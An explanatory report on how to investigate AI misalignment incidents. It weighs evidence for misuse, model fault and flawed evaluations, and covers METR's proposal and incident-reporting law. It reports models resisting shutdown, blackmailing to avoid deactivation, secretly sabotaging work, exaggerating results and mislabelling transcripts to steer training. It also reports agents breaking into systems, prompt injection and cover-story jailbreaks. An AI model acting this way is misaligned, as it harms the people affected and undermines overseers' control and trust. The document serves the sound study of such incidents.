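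One way around this is to have a language model invent the outside services' responses. Anthropic did this when it restarted its models partway through the saved transcripts, after editing the evidence in front of them. The company warns that its edits and simulated responses could not perfectly reproduce the original setting. Restarting partway also leaves the earlier misbehaviour in the transcript, and the model may simply be continuing it. A full simulation from the beginning avoids that problem, but the agent may notice the simulation and behave differently as a result.

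The model may no longer be available either. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the activity and closed it to research, so the outside investigators could not query it. Testing a related model can provide clues about what happened, but that model may behave differently. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time.

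Even a perfect copy won't repeat the run, because models choose their words partly at random. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran the later part of the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Reruns can also miss a behaviour entirely by chance. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 independent reruns is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The problem is much worse for incidents from very large experiments. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has an 86% chance of appearing among 20,000 agents, but only a 1% chance of appearing in 100 reruns. If no rerun shows the behaviour, investigators should report the highest rate compatible with that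 result, which for 20 reruns is about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

Late discovery makes all of these problems worse. OpenAI did not learn until August 2026 that its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. By then, a network log kept for 30 days would be gone, and the portal might have changed.

Anthropic found one of its four incidents about seven months after it happened. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included an incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic could find the January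 incident only because it still had the transcripts, and a company that had deleted them after six months would have missed it.

### METR's proposal for outside investigations

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. "Propensity" here means inclination. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, deeper investigations of the worst ones.

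As The Decoder describes it, the proposal has two groups of questions. The first covers what happened and how far it went:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it take active steps to deceive people, or collude with other copies?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

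The second group is about root causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

To answer these questions, METR asks to run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, and interview staff. It also wants to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. Its most demanding request is for ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

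This list would help most in finding knowing violations and concealment. It would help less in finding misuse, which requires account records and evidence of where each instruction came from. Even full access may not reveal a root cause. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence and could not find a single source. It did find examples of such reasoning in training, but they did not become more common as training went on.

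The main argument for letting outsiders investigate is that the developer has an interest in the answer. Blaming a faulty test usually does a developer less harm than admitting that its model knowingly broke the rules. Developers can correct themselves, as Anthropic did over its models' stated beliefs, but when a company hasn't revised its account, the public can't tell whether the account is correct. Invited outsiders solve only part of this problem. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies it examines.

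Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a US federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a weaker arrangement, in which "embedded evaluators" work inside their offices. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

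### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some records. A chain of thought, for example, can reveal to competitors how a company trained its model. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI let the investigators read complete transcripts but limited how much raw reasoning they could publish, and they paraphrased the rest. That is a reasonable compromise if the investigators can say whether the removed material affects their conclusions. In this case, they stated that it did not, except where noted.

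Security is another reason. An outside investigator may need access to unreleased models, or to models without their usual protections, and a thief could use either. Investigators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys through a dashboard for managing agents. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, though they could have reached some sensitive model output. METR keeps its most sensitive material behind internal barriers. Having investigators work on the developer's premises further reduces the risk of theft, but it gives the developer more control over the investigators' time and tools.

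The hardest objection to answer is that demanding too much may lead companies to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues write that this risk affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A company that expects every admission to bring weeks of hostile scrutiny may stop admitting problems, or stop looking for them. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe cases than those in its incident catalogue. A legal duty to report weakens the objection, because a company would have to break the law to avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

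### What the law requires

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its Commitment 9, a company that signs must send a first report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

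- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company doesn't need proof before it reports. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough in the infrastructure case. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

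The Code also requires a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Ezell and colleagues complained that an earlier draft required this analysis without explaining how to do it. The final version is more specific about what the analysis must contain, but still gives no method for choosing between rival causes. Companies must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

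The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. From August 2, 2026, the Commission can also enforce the rules by requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. As enacted, the law does not require a root-cause analysis.

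Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face intrusion might meet that definition, since the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, but a company could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, and he wants Congress to make it mandatory. Under both the EU Code and SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so an incident that nobody notices for two months can still be reported on time.

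## Evidence that a person misused the system

To diagnose misuse, investigators must show that a person supplied the harmful goal or knowingly steered the system towards it. An employee who tells an agent to finish a job "whatever it takes" may help cause a break-in, but if they neither wanted nor expected one, they were only careless. Investigators don't need to identify the person, because they can prove that somebody planted an instruction without finding out who did.

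The skill of an attack is weak evidence of who or what was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is running an operation. One French-speaking hacktivist using Claude got inside at least 14 organisations. An intrusion that no person intended can also look like a criminal attack, as the one at Hugging Face did at first.

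### Tracing the goal to its first appearance

The central test is to find where the harmful goal first appears in the record, and who put it there:

1. State the harmful goal narrowly. In the invoice case it is "log in to the other firm's server". "Get the sample file" was a legitimate goal.
2. Work backwards from the harmful act through everything the agent had in its context, including its reasoning, the results of its tool calls, the user's messages, the system prompt and any notes from earlier sessions.
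3. At the earliest point where the goal appears, establish who or what wrote the text and how it reached the agent.
4. Rerun the task without that text. If the agent pursues the goal just as often, the text probably wasn't the source.

If the employee's instructions named the server, the evidence points to the employee. If a comment beside the key told any agent reading it to log in, the evidence points to someone who could edit that file. If the idea of logging in first appears in the agent's own reasoning, just after it fails to find the missing file, that suggests the agent acted on its own.

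An instruction's first appearance in one transcript may not be its first appearance overall. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, which it calls GTG-10007, that saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions. A lead agent also divided the work among many subagents. A single subagent's transcript would show an order from another AI and no human, so investigators have to search the lead agent's transcript and then its earlier sessions. They also have to trace instructions found in a shared file, because another agent may have written them, as happened when OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in the company's package store.

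The test is hardest to apply when a person splits a harmful goal into smaller tasks. Each task may look like ordinary technical work, and the goal may never appear in the agent's context. Investigators then have to consider requests across sessions and accounts and ask what they would achieve together.

### Five routes to misuse

A person can misuse an agent through an account they are entitled to use, someone else's account, or privileged access to the system. An outsider can plant instructions in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A person can also fine-tune the model to cause harm, by training it further on examples chosen for that purpose.

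| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Why it can look autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | A request for the harmful act, or a reworded request after a refusal | A complete record of inputs containing only the legitimate task | The agent works unattended for hours and chooses most of the steps |
| Stolen account | Requests from unfamiliar machines, with no matching runs in the owner's logs | The requests match runs that the owner's own harness started | The owner sees its account doing something that nobody there asked for |
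| Insider | An unexplained change to the system prompt, harness, permissions or safeguards shortly before the act | The behaviour began before the change, or continues after staff reverse it | The user's messages are innocent, and the change is not among them |
| Prompt injection | The agent read planted text before it changed course, and misbehaves in reruns only when the text is there | Nothing the agent read contained such text, or it does the same without it | The agent abandons the user's task partway through for no visible reason |
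| Malicious fine-tuning | The training examples teach a harmful behaviour that the original model lacks | The original model behaves the same way | The harmful tendency seems to be the model's own |

How an authorised user responds to the model's objection is often the best evidence of intent. One operator in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran a pro-Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic and had Claude score the staff's articles. When Claude flagged that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. A person who rewords a request to get past an objection has probably understood it. Rewording is weaker evidence when the first request was unclear, because honest users also rephrase unclear requests.

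Unattended activity is only weak evidence that an authorised user didn't direct the system. GTG-10007 had 13 agents that collected publicly available military and government material on a schedule, with no person involved in each run. Investigators who looked only at the hours around a run would find nobody giving orders, because the people had made their decisions earlier, when they built the system and chose what it should collect.

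Stolen accounts can point investigators to the wrong person or organisation. Anthropic lists "cover" among the reasons criminals steal API keys (the credentials a program uses to call a model), because the activity then appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with the key owners' own. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services.

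A company whose API key has been stolen might see a bill for hacking that none of its staff requested and conclude that its own agent had gone rogue. The quickest check is to compare the provider's list of requests with the company's record of runs. Hacking requests that match none of those runs suggest that someone else used the key. If the requests match the company's runs, a stolen key is an unlikely explanation, unless the thief was also using the company's machines.

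An insider can change things that an ordinary user can't, such as the system prompt. Dated versions of the prompt, like those that mattered in the Grok case of May 2025, would reveal such a change, and access records can show which staff account made it. But staff often change prompts and permissions for good reasons, and a routine change can have bad effects that nobody expected. Investigators therefore need evidence that the person knew what the change would do, such as a test they ran beforehand or an attempt to avoid the usual review.

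### Prompt injection as a rival to autonomous action

Prompt injection is the kind of misuse most easily confused with an agent acting on its own, because the user did nothing wrong and the damage came from the agent's machine. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who placed malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and obtained the credentials stored there, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. An investigator who had only the evaluation task and the outgoing traffic could easily have concluded that the agent had leaked secrets on its own during a test. The attacker then used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets, so anyone tracing those later requests by account would have traced them to the vendor.

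To rule out injection, investigators need the full content of every page, file and tool result as the agent read it, not just a list of web addresses, because an attacker can remove planted text afterwards. Agents ignore many of the instructions they read, so investigators who find such text must also show that it came before the change in behaviour and that it affects the behaviour in reruns. They also have to show that somebody meant to influence the agent, since it may have followed an instruction that nobody planted, such as an old note telling staff to "use the key below".

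### Malicious fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a model can give it a harmful tendency that doesn't appear in any later prompt. The natural test is to compare the tuned model with the original, and it requires the training data as well. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested this approach on eight maliciously tuned models and five benign ones, with each audit repeated 20 times. An AI auditor could read the training examples, question both versions of each model and run tests before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. At a threshold where 1% of the audits of benign models raised a false alarm, the auditor caught the malicious tuning in 56.2% of the audits of maliciously tuned models. When it could question the models but not see the training data, it caught the tuning in 1.4%.

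The data made such a difference because some tuned models behave normally until they receive a particular signal. In one attack, the training examples taught the model a secret code. The model looked fairly safe when questioned in English but answered harmful requests written in the code. The auditor learned the code from the examples and used it to question both models. Only the tuned one gave a harmful answer.

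A positive result at that threshold is about 56 times more likely for a malicious model than for a benign one. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 (43.8% divided by 99%), so it reduces the odds of malicious tuning by only a little more than half. Both figures are rough, because the false-alarm rate comes from just 100 audits of five benign models.

Harm after fine-tuning doesn't prove bad intent. Egler and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, which accounted for some of the auditor's false alarms. They also discuss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. An investigator without the training history could mistake this behavior for a goal the model had developed on its own. One of the benign models was trained on insecure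 code presented as educational, which does not cause emergent misalignment. To show misuse, investigators therefore need signs that the person expected the harm, such as training examples built around a hidden signal or later requests that use that signal.

### When the logs contain no malicious prompt

Finding no malicious prompt is strong evidence against misuse only if the logs would have contained one and an investigator would have recognised it. Suppose the probability of misuse is 50% before anyone checks the logs. If the logs are complete and an investigator has a 95% chance of recognising a malicious prompt, finding none lowers the probability to 5%. If only 60% of the inputs survive, the probability falls only to 30%. If the person also disguised the request so well that an investigator would recognise it only half the time, the probability falls only to 41%.

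This calculation assumes that the missing 40% is a random sample, which is optimistic. Ordinary gaps, such as logs the company deleted on schedule, may be close to random, but people who want to cause harm can choose channels that investigators won't see.

A single provider may see only a small part of a misuse campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. Someone looking only for harmful requests that ChatGPT had fulfilled would have missed the campaign.

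Routine office paperwork can contain evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the people behind an influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid discovery. A search for misuse should therefore cover an account's translations, summaries and staff reports as well as its technical requests.

What users write about themselves is only a claim. OpenAI says it could not verify the earnings that romance scammers entered into ChatGPT. For the campaign against the prime minister, its researchers did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user described.

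### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known dispute about misuse concerns a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it named GTG-1002 used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

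The evidence that the goal came from a person is in the operators' decisions. They chose the targets, and they approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In its shorter post of the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full Anthropic report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the framework that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and that an operator would then enter a target and click a button. On this account, the goal first appears in the operator's input.

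Evidence of misuse would be much harder to find in the transcript of one subtask than in a record of the whole attack. The operators told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Their framework kept track of each attack and divided it into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually. An investigator with only one of those transcripts would see an apparently authorised test and could reasonably conclude that nobody had asked for anything harmful.

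Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently, based on the pace of activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them. The pace shows that nobody typed each request by hand, but it is weaker evidence of Claude's independence, because the framework was also software and could have sent requests quickly without Claude deciding much. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

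Outside experts doubted the estimate. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought it was closer to advanced automation than true autonomy. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that the public doesn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Klein himself said the operation was not fully automatic, although he thought it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. The exact share matters for judging Claude's abilities but has little bearing on misuse, because the operators would have supplied the goal whether Claude did 50% of the work or 90%.

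Claude also exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic says the operators had to check everything Claude claimed. Investigators have to do the same, because Claude wrote the campaign's running notes, including the lists of stolen credentials. A count of break-ins based only on those notes might include some that never happened.

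The public evidence on who the operators were is thinner. Anthropic said with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations, and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These breaks suggest that people were involved, since an AI agent doesn't need time off, but another group could copy the schedule to appear Chinese. MITRE, which maintains a public database of attack methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

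Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check these claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that the company had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let others recognise the same attacker. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist's complaint that the report didn't identify the tools or the stolen information. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories under information-sharing agreements, and that he could not reveal all the evidence for the link to China. Private sharing may help defenders, but it doesn't let the public judge whether the attack was correctly attributed.

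Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something privately, and she suggested that they wanted to be seen. That is possible, but it is speculation about motive, and one group's habits are a poor guide to what another would risk.

A related case had better public evidence. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity published in October 2025 on a group it called UTA0388. Volexity included technical indicators and explained that no single item could prove the group used AI, but that the odd decisions, pace and variety of its campaigns together supported this conclusion. OpenAI said in *Cyber Operation* (2025) that accounts it had banned overlapped with that group and with another that a different firm had tracked. At least one ChatGPT account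 was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such a link is valuable because it connects the provider's account records with outside evidence.

Most of the criticism of Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 therefore concerns who the operators were and how much Claude did alone. The critics largely agree with Anthropic that people set the goal, and several think it understated the human role. The evidence that people set the goal still comes mostly from Anthropic, which has an interest in the incident being classed as misuse. But Anthropic also admitted that its model had done most of the hacking, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to protect its reputation.

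### When the agent goes further than the person asked

A person can set a harmful goal and the agent can then exceed it. Suppose the employee in the invoice case did tell the agent to take the sample file from the other firm's server with the old key. The agent does so, then copies the firm's customer database as well, reasoning that it might be useful later. Calling the whole incident misuse would hide the second problem, so investigators should examine each step separately:

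| Step | Where the idea first appears | Did the employee authorise it? | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with the other firm's key | Employee's instructions | Yes | Misuse |
| Download the sample file | Employee's instructions | Yes | Misuse |
| Copy the customer database | Agent's reasoning | No | Mistake or knowing violation |

The but-for test can't distinguish these steps because all three depend on the employee's instructions, without which the agent would never have logged in. A more useful test is to rerun the agent with the same instructions plus an explicit requirement to take only the sample file. If it still copies the database, loose wording can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't, the original wording probably contributed, but that result alone doesn't rule out a fault in the model.

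Authorisation is harder to judge when the order is broad. Anthropic found that criminals often gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a wide range of targets, and left the details to it. They often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. A person who gives such an order has authorised the theft of a particular database even if they have never heard of it, but they have not obviously authorised the agent to destroy it afterwards, so the destruction would need its own explanation.

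By this standard, most of Claude's independent work for GTG-1002 fell within its operators' instructions. Claude worked out which systems the stolen credentials opened and which data had intelligence value because the operators had told it to. Anthropic doesn't report that Claude pursued any aim the operators hadn't set. The operators are mainly responsible for the intrusions, regardless of how much of the work they delegated.

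The developer can still be responsible for how far a misuser gets. Claude's training did not stop it from carrying out the attacks once the operators gave it a cover story, and Anthropic noticed the campaign only after sustained activity. Banning the accounts removed those operators' access, but another group could have used the same story. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing earlier warning systems.

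## Evidence that the evaluation was at fault

A faulty evaluation can misdescribe what an AI did, and correcting the description can show that there was no incident. A flaw in the test can also cause harmful behaviour, in which case finding the flaw explains the incident but doesn't undo it. Even if the invoice agent logged in to the other firm's server because the sample file was missing, that firm's data has still left its server.

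*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten alarming cases, which include both kinds of error. In one, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a specified tool, but it disobeyed when the tool stopped working. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped when a researcher, Singh, told the model what to do if the tool failed. The model really had broken its instructions, but they hadn't covered a tool failure. In another case, testers put fake defamatory material about Anthropic into Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up different results. Anthropic found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. The model did invent the results, but it probably wasn't inclined to deceive people.

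| Flaw | What it does | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Causes behaviour | Nobody can pass within the agent's permissions |
| Conflicting or incomplete instructions | Causes behaviour | The behaviour stops when the instructions say what takes priority |
| Open sandbox | Lets behaviour do real damage | Network logs show a route that the test plan excludes |
| Faulty scorer | Misdescribes behaviour | A correct solution fails, or a fake one passes |
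| Leaked answers | Misdescribes ability | Performance falls on new tasks of the same difficulty |
| Role-play taken for intent | Misdescribes motive | The behaviour stops when the model has reason to think the consequences are real |

When investigators find one of these flaws, they also have to ask why other models behaved differently under the same flaw before they blame the test. All seven models in Ozer and Nti's experiment faced the same contradictory test, and two of them never cheated.

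### Five checks, in order

1. Confirm that the task is solvable. Someone who didn't write it should solve it with only the agent's tools and permissions. Some tasks are impossible from the start, as some in ExploitGym were before the Hugging Face intrusion, but others become impossible partway through. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, the target machine shut down after 24 hours while the model was still working on it. In another, the model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The command for abandoning the task also failed, so investigators should test the exits as well.
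2. Inspect the scorer. Read its code, or the instructions if it is an AI judge, and write down exactly what it accepts as a pass.
3. Run known-good and known-bad solutions through it. In the invoice case, the good solution is an honest repair with the sample file in place. A bad one is a program that prints the expected totals without reading any invoices.
4. Read a random sample of transcripts. Transcripts that someone picked out for being alarming can't show how often the scorer is wrong. If it mislabels one run in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one of its errors.
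5. Correct the instructions and run the task again. Investigators should repair only the flaw. If they restore the sample file and also add a warning about other people's keys, they won't know which change stopped the logins.

The rerun comes last because it depends on the other checks. With a broken scorer, it would only produce a second wrong count.

### Scorers that get it wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that AI companies used for years to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. Faulty tests lower a model's score by failing correct work, while leaked answers raise it by letting the model pass tasks it can't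 otherwise do. An investigator who relied on the score could therefore underestimate or overestimate what the model was able to do.

AI judges can also mislabel transcripts because of what they are told the labels will be used for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, the error rate on the same transcripts fell to 16.7%.

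Some of the judges' reasoning explains the difference. One judge wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant", objected to what training on that label would do, and answered "compliant". Judges from four other developers had error rates of 1% to 14% under the original prompt. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they chose refusals that Claude models tend to agree with, and other models may mislabel other kinds of cases.

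A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. When the judges had an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. Claude Opus 4.8's measured error rate rose from 50% to 74.4% when the researchers let it write longer answers. Investigators who use an AI judge should avoid telling it what its labels are for and compare its labels with a person's on a random sample.

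Even when a scorer works as intended, the result can also depend on how evaluators choose to count cheating. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The figure is higher when cheating counts as a pass rather than a failure, and here the highest result is at least 23 times the lowest.

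How to score a cheating run depends on the question being asked. The run shows that the model could get a passing score, but not whether it could have done the task without cheating. If a developer forecast the model's ability under one scoring rule and an investigator measures it under another, that ability can seem to have jumped when only the rule has changed.

### Shutdown resistance and blackmail

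Two well-known findings that seemed to show self-preservation in AI models turned out to depend heavily on the instructions.

In the shutdown experiments, models solved maths problems in an environment with a mechanism that would shut them down. Some disabled the mechanism, even when instructed not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced the behaviour to a conflict between completing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority, the behaviour disappeared.

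This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, because such a drive should have persisted after the clarification. It is much weaker evidence that the behaviour was harmless. The models interfered despite an instruction not to, and someone who needs to stop a real agent quickly may not have specified beforehand which instructions take priority. The original finding is still a failure to follow instructions, even if self-preservation was the wrong explanation.

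It is harder to tell whether the evaluation was at fault in the blackmail experiments. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to deactivate the AI and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the deactivation. Hopman and colleagues later tested the effect of one line in the prompt, which told the model to analyse its situation and what it meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the user 86% of the time with that line and 18% of the time without it. Macar and colleagues found that the sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

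If the line never prevented any blackmail, about four in five of the cases would not have happened without it. The remaining 18% might come from other features of the scenario, since the designers had deliberately removed the alternatives. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that if a model tried to email the chief executive, the team would add a line saying that he was on a plane. They continued until the harmful act looked like the best option.

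Lynch defends the study by saying that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone and that they could always have accepted being replaced. He also wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible, to educate people about the risks. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said they had always made clear that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use. These are fair answers to the charge that the team misled people, but they also limit what the study can show. It established that the models could choose blackmail under some conditions. The 86% rate came from a scenario designed to produce blackmail, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do it elsewhere.

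Lynch and colleagues are more open about this limit in their 2026 follow-up. They note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and they describe new failures, also found by deliberate searching. In one scenario, a fictional AI laboratory plans an experiment to which the model has objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would provoke it. An incident investigator can use such studies to think of possible explanations but shouldn't use them to set prior odds.

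### *Lessons from a Chimp*

In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised such tests more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. *Lessons from a Chimp* compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people in charge of it, with work in the 1970s, when scientists excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. According to Transformer, AISI complained that many scheming studies relied on anecdotes, lacked a hypothesis, a control condition or a clear theory, and exaggerated their conclusions.

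A control condition is a comparison case without the supposed cause. For the shutdown experiments, one control would replace the shutdown mechanism with an obstacle that doesn't threaten the model, such as a full disk. If models bypassed both obstacles equally often, self-preservation would not be needed to explain the behavior.

Researchers in the field mostly replied that the criticism was too general. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, felt that AISI had grouped his work with weaker studies, although AISI had credited his 2024 paper with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, one of the blackmail researchers, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest. He agreed that the field needed better experimental design but thought AI was changing too quickly for the field to do without faster, rougher studies. AISI had written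 that not all of its criticisms applied to every paper.

Others went further than AISI. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, argued that scheming requires intent, so a model has to act of its own accord. José Orallo of Cambridge said that researchers need to know how likely the behaviour is, under what conditions it occurs and why, and that finding one prompt that produces it isn't enough. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, took the report as proof that the tests were designed to get headlines, although AISI had called for better methods because it took the risks seriously.

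The critics are right that a single dramatic transcript is poor evidence of a general tendency. After an actual incident, investigators can show that the behaviour happened without showing that it is common, but they need controls to explain why it happened.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model will seem safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, and more dangerous than it is if it misbehaves because it thinks misbehavior is expected in the test.

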